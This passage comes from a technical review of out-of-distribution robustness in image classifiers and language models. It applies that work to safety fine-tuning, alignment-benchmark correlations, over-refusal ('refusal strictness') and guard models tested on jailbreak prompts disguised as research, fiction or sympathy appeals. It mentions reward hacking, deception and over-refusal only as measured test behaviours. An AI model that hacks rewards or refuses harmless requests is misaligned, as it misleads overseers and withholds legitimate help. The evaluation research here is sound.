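The first term multiplies m by the same factor, a/c, for every classifier. The second depends on θ·u/‖θ‖, the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always almost perpendicular, and this cosine is typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.003 for 100,000. The second term therefore almost vanishes, and the classifiers lie close to a line with slope a/c. With a = 0.7 and c = 1, the values in one of the paper's simulations, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy should score about 87.5% after the shift, and one with 80% should score about 72%. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in the simulation.

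The argument fails if somebody chooses u after looking at the classifiers. An attacker can point the shift against θ, which makes the cosine −1 instead of roughly 0.003, so the second term is no longer small. Classifiers with equal ID accuracy can then have very different out-of-distribution accuracy, depending on how their weights align with the attack. A trend measured on translated requests therefore gives little reason to expect one under jailbreaks written for a particular model.

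A change in covariance, meaning how much the data vary in each direction and together, can also stop classifiers from falling on a line. Suppose the original clouds are stretched, with covariance matrix Σ, and the shift adds equal noise of variance s² in every direction. The probit of the accuracy falls from θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ) to θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²), and the size of the drop depends on which directions the classifier uses. For example, suppose two classifiers both have 95% ID accuracy, but one relies on a direction in which the data have variance 0.1 and the other on a direction with variance 1. After added noise of variance 0.5, the first scores 75% and the second 91%. If the shift instead multiplied Σ by a constant, every classifier's probit would shrink by the same factor, so the classifiers would still fall on a line.

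Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images by replacing the independent pixel noise with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good evidence that covariance is one cause. But covariance doesn't explain Camelyon17, and it is hard to specify for a change from English to Zulu.

### When higher scores go with worse results elsewhere

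Higher ID accuracy can also go with lower OOD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and between 1 and 10 epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every pretrained network, longer training went with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. They also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range of scores, and their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

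Earlier studies could have missed this because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers with 10 epochs of training and put all ten pretrained networks on one graph, the falling pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical streak of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Many studies also save only the copy of each model with the best ID score, which discards the evidence of any trade-off. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets, but they say it is hard to estimate how common the problem is.

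Their explanation is that training data contain spurious features, which predict the right answer in training but become unreliable elsewhere. In an invented example, a program estimates a number from two clues with independent errors. The first clue has an error variance of 1 everywhere. The second has an error variance of 0.25 in the training data and 4 elsewhere. The best mixture for the training data puts a weight of 0.2 on the first clue and 0.8 on the second. Compared with using the first clue alone, this mixture cuts the ID error from 1 to 0.2 but raises the OOD error from 1 to 2.6. In refusal training, the suspicious wording that o3 relied on could be a clue of the second kind.

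Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 image classifiers on satellite photographs in which the region was a spurious clue to the right answer. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together despite the spurious clue. When the researchers added many wrong labels and trained until the classifiers had memorised all of them, the correlation turned negative. When they stopped training before that point, it stayed positive but was weaker.

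A classifier has to give weight to irrelevant details to fit a wrong label, because the relevant features point to the right answer. Sanyal and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that a larger number of such details can make errors under a shift more likely. The proof assumes that the weights on those details are not tiny, that the shift pushes against them on average, and that the classifier's decisions before the shift are not too clear-cut. In their simulations with some wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. Developers who fine-tune on a few thousand labelled requests can probably train long enough for the model to memorise them, so they have reason to check the labels and to test copies saved earlier in training.

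ID and OOD accuracy can be positively correlated over a whole OOD test set but negatively correlated on a subset of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure that searches for such a subset. On 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was 0.86, but the procedure found 55,000 of those images on which it was −0.60. For models ranging from BERT to GPT-2 that detected toxic online comments, the correlation was −0.3 or below on a subset containing nearly half of the comments.

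A search for exceptions tends to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. For the X-rays, the correlation stayed negative, though weaker, when the two sets had entirely different architectures. Random groups of the same size still showed a positive correlation. It is less clear that anyone could have identified these groups in advance, since one pleural condition appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a modest difference. Even so, a safety developer has good reason to plot types of harm separately, because an average over all unfamiliar requests could rise while refusals of one type fell.

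Researchers disagree about what a clear line means. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading OOD tests show a positive trend because they leave out the shifts that would make spurious features mislead a model. On that view, a clear line is a sign that the test's shifts are too mild. The argument is convincing for anyone worried about spurious features, but a developer who expects mostly mild changes, such as new topics in the same style, can still learn a lot from a test with a clear line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes an intermediate case, a moon-shaped relationship between groups within a dataset when a spurious correlation is present. Surpluses measured against a straight baseline would be misleading there.

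### Language models

Language models show similar regularities, at least before any safety training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They measured loss instead of accuracy. Loss is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the actual text or, on a question, to the correct answer. The losses on two datasets, Lₓ and L_y, followed the curve

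L_y ≈ K × (Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y,

where Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and K and κ come from the fit. If both minimum losses are subtracted, the curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Different pretraining text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one collection moved it a little. Model size, context length (how much text the model can read at once) and optimiser settings had little or no effect. Replacing Llama, which uses the common transformer design, with Mamba, which has a quite different design, also made little difference. Similarly, most training choices for image classifiers do not move the line.

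The study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is weaker evidence about safety scores than its number of checkpoints suggests. It had no matched pairs of ID and OOD tests, and it plotted all models against their loss on one collection of web text, even models trained on other text. The models the team trained themselves had about 420 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems. Loss can also improve smoothly while behaviour stays the same. On one set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve although its accuracy never rose above chance. Similarly, a model could assign steadily more probability to refusing a translated request and still answer it every time.

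Work on fine-tuned language models tends to assume that ID and OOD scores rise together. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tunes models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and scores them on several OOD tests. It then measures the correlation between two OOD scores after removing what the ID score predicts. Without this correction, almost any two tests would appear to agree, because models with better ID scores would tend to do better on both. The correction is similar to effective robustness, and both depend on how well the ID score predicts each OOD score.

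## What has moved image and text models above the trend

Few methods have moved image classifiers above the trend, and most methods designed to do so have failed. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust. Some had trained on adversarial examples or on blurred, noisy or restyled images, and others had changed the architecture. The 213 test conditions included synthetic shifts, in which researchers alter existing images, and seven natural shifts, which use unaltered photographs or video frames from other sources.

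The robust models often did well on synthetic shifts, especially the kind they had trained on, but little of this carried over to natural shifts. Effective robustness to alterations such as blur and noise had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

Models trained on more data were the main exception to the trend. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 categories of photograph instead of 1,000 scored 2.1 points above the trend. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above it, and one trained on 300 million images from JFT, an internal Google collection, scored 1.1 points above it. These gains are small for so much data. The JFT network still lost 7.5 points on the new test, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300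 million images scored 0.23 points below the trend, so quantity alone can't explain the gains.

Taori and colleagues also trained networks on only 500, 250 or 125 of the ImageNet categories. This made no difference to effective robustness, and neither did cutting the number of images. More examples from the same source therefore seem to move a model along the trend, while data from other sources is needed to raise it above the trend. The team couldn't rule out that the number of examples starts to affect effective robustness in datasets larger than ImageNet.

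A few other methods worked on particular shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained network had a ρ of +22.7 points and a τ of +5.7. On one of the video tests, training on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of +5.4 and a τ of +6.3. Neither kind of training helped consistently on the other natural shifts, so a researcher with only one OOD test could easily have mistaken either result for a general gain.

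Adversarial training's most instructive result came from video tests, which start with one frame and include up to twenty neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. The ID score is accuracy on the starting frame. For the OOD score, a classifier has to label every frame in the group correctly. Adversarially trained models averaged a ρ of +6.7 points on one such test, probably because they had trained against small changes in pixels, which is also how neighbouring frames differ. But among variants of ResNet-50, adversarial training gave the results mentioned earlier, an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5. It had reduced ordinary accuracy so much that the plain network did better even on the shifted frames.

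### CLIP and the role of data

The first large gains came from CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP models *zero-shot*, meaning without training on ImageNet. To classify a photograph, a CLIP model compares it with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the best match. Across seven natural shifts, these models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under the shift by up to 75%.

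CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, and any of them could have produced the gain. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five candidates:

- the number of training images
- where the images came from
- the captions used in training
- the captions used to classify new images
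- the contrastive loss, a training objective that rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption and not to others

One experiment tested the effect of training captions using the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It compared a CLIP model trained on the photographs with this text to an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs with category labels. Both followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

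They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the varied images but removing most of the language. They trained a network on the 15 million images in YFCC-15M without the captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shifts. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

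The other possible causes didn't explain the gain either. Rewording the captions used for classification raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, much as answering at random does. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness, and the earlier experiments with smaller training sets had already provided evidence against size as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the gain comes almost entirely from the source of the images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images that nobody has sorted into categories.

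The experiments are convincing because they separate factors that CLIP had changed together. But the caption-trained models in the two main comparisons scored below 40% on ImageNet, about half the score of OpenAI's best CLIP model. Captions might matter more in stronger models. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions contribute to robustness, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

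CLIP also does badly where its training data are thin. Radford and colleagues found that it labelled only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits correctly, which is worse than a simple regression on the raw pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no similar images. Shi and colleagues later showed that CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models largely disappears once the baseline includes a score on data like CLIP's own. This suggests that the advantage comes more from training on a wider range of images than from a better way of handling unfamiliar ones.

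### How fine-tuning removes the gain

Radford and colleagues also used the ImageNet training set to fit a new final layer to CLIP. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, an improvement that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy under the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 3.8 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds. Versions fitted to only a few examples per category kept more of their effective robustness than the version fitted to the full training set.

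*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tracked this loss epoch by epoch. Pretrained networks peaked well above the trend partway through fine-tuning and then fell back, while networks trained from random weights never rose much above it. By the end of fine-tuning, the pretrained networks' surplus had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising as the surplus shrank, so a developer watching only those two scores would have missed the loss.

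Larger and more varied pretraining datasets raised the peak. An extra round of training on ordinary ImageNet before the final fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered it by about 1 point.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget what they learned in pretraining. They mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. As a network learned CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63% with the added images, compared with 39% without them, but its effective robustness on the new task was no better. Changing the difficulty of the examples during training didn't preserve effective robustness either.

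Later studies mostly agree that fine-tuning reduces robustness, but not on how much. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned a range of CLIP models on ImageNet and found that their robustness fell but remained significant for almost all pretraining datasets. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) reports a similar loss in the reconstruction of medical scans. A model trained on varied scans and then fine-tuned on one more dataset improved on that dataset but got worse on all the others.

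### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A pretrained network turns each input into features, and a final layer combines the features into an answer. For a new task, developers usually attach a new final layer with random or zero weights and train the whole network at once. Early errors come mostly from the new layer, but training also changes the features, mainly for inputs like those in the training data.

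In a small invented example, the right answer for an input (a, b) is a + b, and pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, h = a + b. The final layer multiplies h by a number v, which starts at 0. In every training example, b is 0.

If training changes only v, then v rises to 1 and the model is right for every input. If training changes the feature as well, v and the feature's weight on a grow together until their product is 1. With small training steps, this happens when v is 0.79 and the weight on a is 1.27. The weight on b stays at 1, because b was always 0 and never affected the error. The model now computes

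0.79 × (1.27a + b) = a + 0.79b.

It is still perfect on inputs like those in training, but it gives b too little weight everywhere else. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*. They prove that in two-layer linear networks, full fine-tuning has a much larger OOD error than training the last layer alone if the pretrained features are close to ideal and the OOD data vary in directions the training data don't cover. This holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem.

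### Training the last layer first

In the invented example, the damage happened because v started in the wrong place. If training first adjusts v alone, the error on the training data reaches zero and the feature has no reason to change. Real features are never ideal, so a second stage that trains all the layers still improves them, but the changes are smaller. Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on image classification, with these average accuracies over six ID tests and ten OOD tests:

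| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Train all layers at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the last layer, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Some of these results also allow a comparison at nearly equal ID scores. On CIFAR-10, training all layers at once gave 97.3% accuracy and training the last layer first gave 97.5%. On STL, a different collection of images in the same categories, the two scored 82.4% and 90.7%. Training the last layer first therefore added about 8 points of effective robustness. On another pair of tests with nearly equal ID scores, it added less than 2.

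The evidence for the mechanism is less decisive than the evidence for the remedy. In one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that ID features will move more, but the difference here is small. Training the last layer first moved both by only about 0.001. The results also supported the prediction about early stopping. Even when training was stopped based on OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on the OOD tests, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone.

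Full fine-tuning beat last-layer training on the two OOD tests that most resembled their ID tests, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were poorer. A later paper, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), found a broader advantage for full fine-tuning. It tested seven fine-tuning methods on six kinds of training image. Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD robustness, at 73%, and last-layer training the lowest, at 61%. Whether it helps to keep the pretrained features fixed probably depends on how well they already suit the new task.

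### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use a remedy that works after fine-tuning is over. They fine-tune a model as usual and then average each weight with its value before fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the list of weights before and θ₁ the list after, the new weights are

(1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. They recommend 0.5 when there is no particular reason to choose another value. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than either of the originals.

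Averaging the two networks' weights works here because one network started from the other's weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Averaging networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than chance.

The table below shows the effect on ρ for ImageNetV2. The ρ values come from applying the baseline trend from Andreassen and colleagues, logit(OOD) = 0.9225 × logit(ID) − 0.4896, to the accuracies that Wortsman and colleagues report for their main CLIP model. The last column is average accuracy on five shifted tests, including ImageNetV2.

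| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Trend predicts | ρ | Five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 64.7% | +5.8 | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 75.5% | +0.3 | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 76.9% | −0.1 | 68.6% |
| All layers, then averaged | 86.8% | 79.5% | 77.7% | +1.8 | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning all the layers raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points, but it eliminated the model's margin above the trend on that test and lowered average accuracy across the five tests by 4.8 points. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original produced a model that beat both on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and the five-test average, but it kept only about a third of the original's margin above the trend on ImageNetV2.

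Part of the explanation comes from the simpler case in which only the last layer changes, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident under most of the shifts and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the averaged output tended to follow whichever model was more accurate. They leave open why averaging works so well when all the layers change.

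Their experiments also showed that ID accuracy can be an unreliable way to choose between training runs. Two runs with learning rates (the size of each training step) ten times apart differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shifts.

All of this work was on image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning, to combine the varied answers of copies saved early in training with the better first-attempt accuracy of later ones. The results show that averaging can help language models, but the experiments didn't test whether it makes them more robust to unfamiliar inputs.

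### Question answering

Language models that answer questions follow a similar pattern. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models on 16 datasets. The in-distribution test was SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages. The other 15 datasets included questions about Amazon reviews, medical articles and film plots. The score was F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

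Models fine-tuned on the full SQuAD training set followed one trend regardless of architecture, and size had little effect on their robustness. Two methods that use adversarial training to improve robustness produced no noticeable gain over the trend, and neither did methods such as LoRA, which train only a small number of weights.

Zero-shot models were above the trend, and so were models that used *in-context learning*, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model's weights don't change. The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. As GPT models were fine-tuned on more examples, from 16 up to 1,024, their SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell.

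The form of the answer also mattered. Models that learned to write their answers as text, using the output layer they already had, kept more of their robustness than models given a new final layer to mark where the answer was in the passage. Feature distortion would predict this, since only the second group had to learn a final layer from scratch, but Awadalla and colleagues didn't test the mechanism.

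There are two reasons to be cautious about the zero-shot surplus. First, the problem that Shi and colleagues found with CLIP applies here too, because SQuAD was unfamiliar to the zero-shot models. Second, the surplus depended on the dataset. On a set of quiz-show questions, only two of the larger zero-shot and in-context models had an advantage.

### Predictions for safety fine-tuning

None of these studies trained a model to refuse harmful requests. The predictions below assume that safety fine-tuning works like the fine-tuning these studies examined, and the predictions could all be wrong.

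More refusal examples of a familiar kind should move a model along the trend. Examples in other languages, from long conversations or with tool calls should lift it above a trend based on plain English requests. The lift should be much smaller if the trend also includes scores on those kinds of request. Training against one kind of artificially altered prompt should do little for requests that are unfamiliar in other ways.

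A model that already refuses a wide range of harmful requests could become less safe if its developer fine-tunes it on a narrow set of refusals. Its score on the narrow set would rise while it refused fewer unfamiliar requests, just as CLIP's accuracy on sketches and renditions fell after fine-tuning. A milder case would be harder to notice, because refusals of both familiar and unfamiliar requests would keep rising while the surplus over the trend peaked and then shrank. The developer could detect this only by saving copies of the model during training and comparing them with a baseline.

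Averaging the weights from before and after such narrow training should recover some of the lost refusals. This prediction is weaker for a model that starts with no safety training. CLIP already classified 76.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly before fine-tuning, whereas a model that rarely refuses has less to contribute, and averaging might simply make the trained model more compliant. However, Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging also helped on two image tests where the zero-shot model had scored below 30%.

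Training the last layer first should matter more for guard models than for chatbots, because a chatbot learns to refuse with its existing output layer, while a guard model like the one Feng and colleagues built gets a new one. If feature distortion causes the loss, a guard model whose new layer was trained first should catch more unfamiliar unsafe conversations than one trained all at once, even when the two have equal recall on familiar ones.

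Two safety training runs that differ only in learning rate could reach the same refusal rate on familiar requests but differ by several points on unfamiliar ones. A developer who picks the final model by its score on familiar requests would then be choosing its behaviour on unfamiliar ones more or less at random.

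## Whether safety scores follow a baseline trend

Testing those predictions requires a baseline trend in which ordinary models' refusal rates on familiar requests predict their refusal rates on unfamiliar ones. The closest evidence comes from studies that gave many language models the same safety tests and checked how well the scores agreed. Most of these studies were designed to evaluate the tests rather than robustness, and they often compare tests of different behaviours, such as flattery and cheating. Measuring effective robustness requires comparing the same behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

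### Correlations between alignment tests

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports scores for 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment tests. The tests included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), harmful requests and health advice. For each pair of tests, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the models, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average across all pairs was 0.107.

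To see what chance would produce, the team shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times. The average correlation fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of the shuffles, so the real correlation, though weak, is probably not due to chance. The team also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the 33 scores that varies most from model to model. It accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data. When the team calculated this component from 32 tests and used it to rank the models on the one left out, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.288.

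Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the tests share some structure, which fits their hypothesis that a model's broad tendencies partly drive its scores on many tests. That hypothesis led them to try training a model on beneficial traits. They caution that the result applies only to this small set of OpenAI models.

With correlations this low, a baseline fitted to a typical pair of these alignment tests would have so much scatter that a robust model would look like an ordinary one. If two sets of scores have a correlation of r, a straight-line fit leaves √(1 − r²) of the original spread unexplained. At r = 0.107 that is 99.4%, so a model's score on one test barely helps predict its score on the other. At r = 0.288 it is still 96%. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, where R² was 0.997, it was about 5%.

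Some pairs of tests were strongly correlated despite the low average. Two tests of sycophancy gave similar rankings, as did two tests of whether a model notices that it lacks the information to answer. But two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not. With 13 models, even unrelated tests will often have a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3, so the results for single pairs are imprecise. Going from sycophancy to reward hacking is also a much bigger change than going from English to Zulu. The low average is good evidence against a single safety score that predicts all the others, but a trend could still exist for a particular shift.

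Results for agents are similar. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks and does not infer a common safety factor. It also shows how small samples can mislead. Two benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that 37 alignment behaviours form a general factor. But it measured all 37 within one framework, and a shared method can make scores agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that having the same scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than having the same stated purpose. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more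 like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-form answers. Correlations between benchmarks meant to measure refusal were often near or below zero.

### When the common cause is capability

Two safety scores can also rise together because both depend on how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between that score and a range of safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

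| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

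About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The paper's title refers to presenting such gains as progress on safety. The models it tested are now very old, and the correlations may well be different today, but the general problem remains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that tests of science, mathematics and programming could predict, the average correlation between the scores fell from 0.107 to 0.063. So capability accounted for a good part of the little agreement between them.

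A baseline based on capability would mislead in two ways. A developer could move a model up the line by making it larger, without any safety training. A model could also rise above the line because it had learned to read Zulu better and so recognised more harmful requests in that language, even if training had made it no less willing to help with them. Capability is less likely to explain a trend among refusal scores, since resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly as capability rose.

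### When the common cause is strictness

The best candidate for a baseline trend comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They gave eight benchmarks to as many as 192 models and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. The method resembles the skill-and-difficulty model of image classifiers described earlier. The probability that a model with ability θ gives the safe answer to a prompt is

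σ(a × (θ − b)),

where b is the prompt's difficulty, a is how sharply the prompt separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit.

Among the 134 models with complete scores, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. The fit (R² = 0.79) is worse than for most of the image tests but good enough to reveal a large surplus. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal, and a single factor explained only 47% of the variance in abilities across all eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%.

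But the models that did well on the two refusal tests did badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Much of the trend exists because some models refuse more requests of all kinds, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the common factor "refusal strictness".

Desai and colleagues also found that models with higher refusal scores tended to over-refuse. But Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found essentially no correlation (−0.032) between the share of harmless requests a model refused and the share of toxic requests it complied with. They conclude that the two kinds of error are independent.

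That result depends heavily on one model. Airavata, from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests, more than three times as many as any other model, and still complied with 11.7% of the toxic ones. Without it, the published rates give a correlation of −0.40, in line with the other two studies, though 20 models are too few to be sure. Airavata does show that strictness and safety don't always go together, as does Qwen-2.5-7B, which refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests and complied with only 0.16% of the toxic ones.

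Strictness is especially a problem for measuring effective robustness because it can depend on how unusual a request looks. If training teaches a model to refuse anything unlike its training examples, the model would answer familiar harmless questions normally but refuse nearly every translated request, harmful or not. It would then score far above the trend on an OOD test of harmful requests.

### A worked example with nine guard models

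Published results for guard models include a real example of this. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, about 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Most of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as corporate security work, academic research, fiction or appeals for sympathy. Each model was scored on accuracy, the share of prompts it correctly blocked or allowed.

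Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that the Granite model generalised best, and that the gap between public and new prompts should matter more than overall accuracy when choosing a guard model.

The two accuracies are available for nine of the models, which is enough to try out the method. The fit below is a new calculation from those published figures and does not appear in Young's paper. On the logit scale, the line is

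logit(new) = −0.69 + 0.13 × logit(public),

with an R² of 0.05. All figures in the table are percentages except the surplus, which is in percentage points.

| Guard model | Public | New | Line predicts | Surplus | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 34.6 | +16.4 | 64.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 | +15.7 | 65.7 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 38.3 | +8.6 | 88.0 |
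| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 38.9 | +2.6 | 91.8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 34.2 | −4.5 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 40.1 | −6.3 | 91.2 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 35.2 | −7.6 | 94.3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 33.5 | −8.7 | 97.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 35.1 | −11.0 | 89.8 |

The line is nearly flat, so accuracy on the public prompts barely predicts accuracy on the new ones. Even that is uncertain with only nine models, since the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.37 to +0.62.

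The two models about 16 points above the line are also the two that most often block harmless prompts. Frequent blocking puts them above the line because it helps much more on the new prompts than on the public ones. According to Young's labels, a guard model should block 135 of the 145 new prompts, or 93%, but only about 62% of the public ones. A guard model that tossed a coin for each prompt would score 50% on both sets. The line predicts 33%, so this model would be nearly 17 points above it, more than any real model in the table. It would also have no gap between the two sets and so rank first on Young's preferred measure. A guard model that blocked every prompt would be about 58 points above the line.

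Separating the two kinds of error changes the ranking. LlamaGuard-3-1B blocked between 47% and 55% of the new harmful prompts, depending on how it handled the ten harmless ones among them. It also blocked 36% of all harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B blocked 29% to 36% of the new harmful prompts but only 9% of the harmless ones. A standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful prompts blocked) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless prompts blocked),

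where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from earlier. A coin toss has a d′ of 0. LlamaGuard-3-1B comes out at 0.3 to 0.5 and Qwen3Guard-8B at 0.8 to 1.0. If the models' internal scores follow bell curves of equal width, then LlamaGuard-3-1B would catch only about 15% to 19% of the new harmful prompts at Qwen3Guard-8B's rate of false alarms. The model with the worst gap in Young's study was probably better at recognising the new attacks than one of the two with the smallest gaps.

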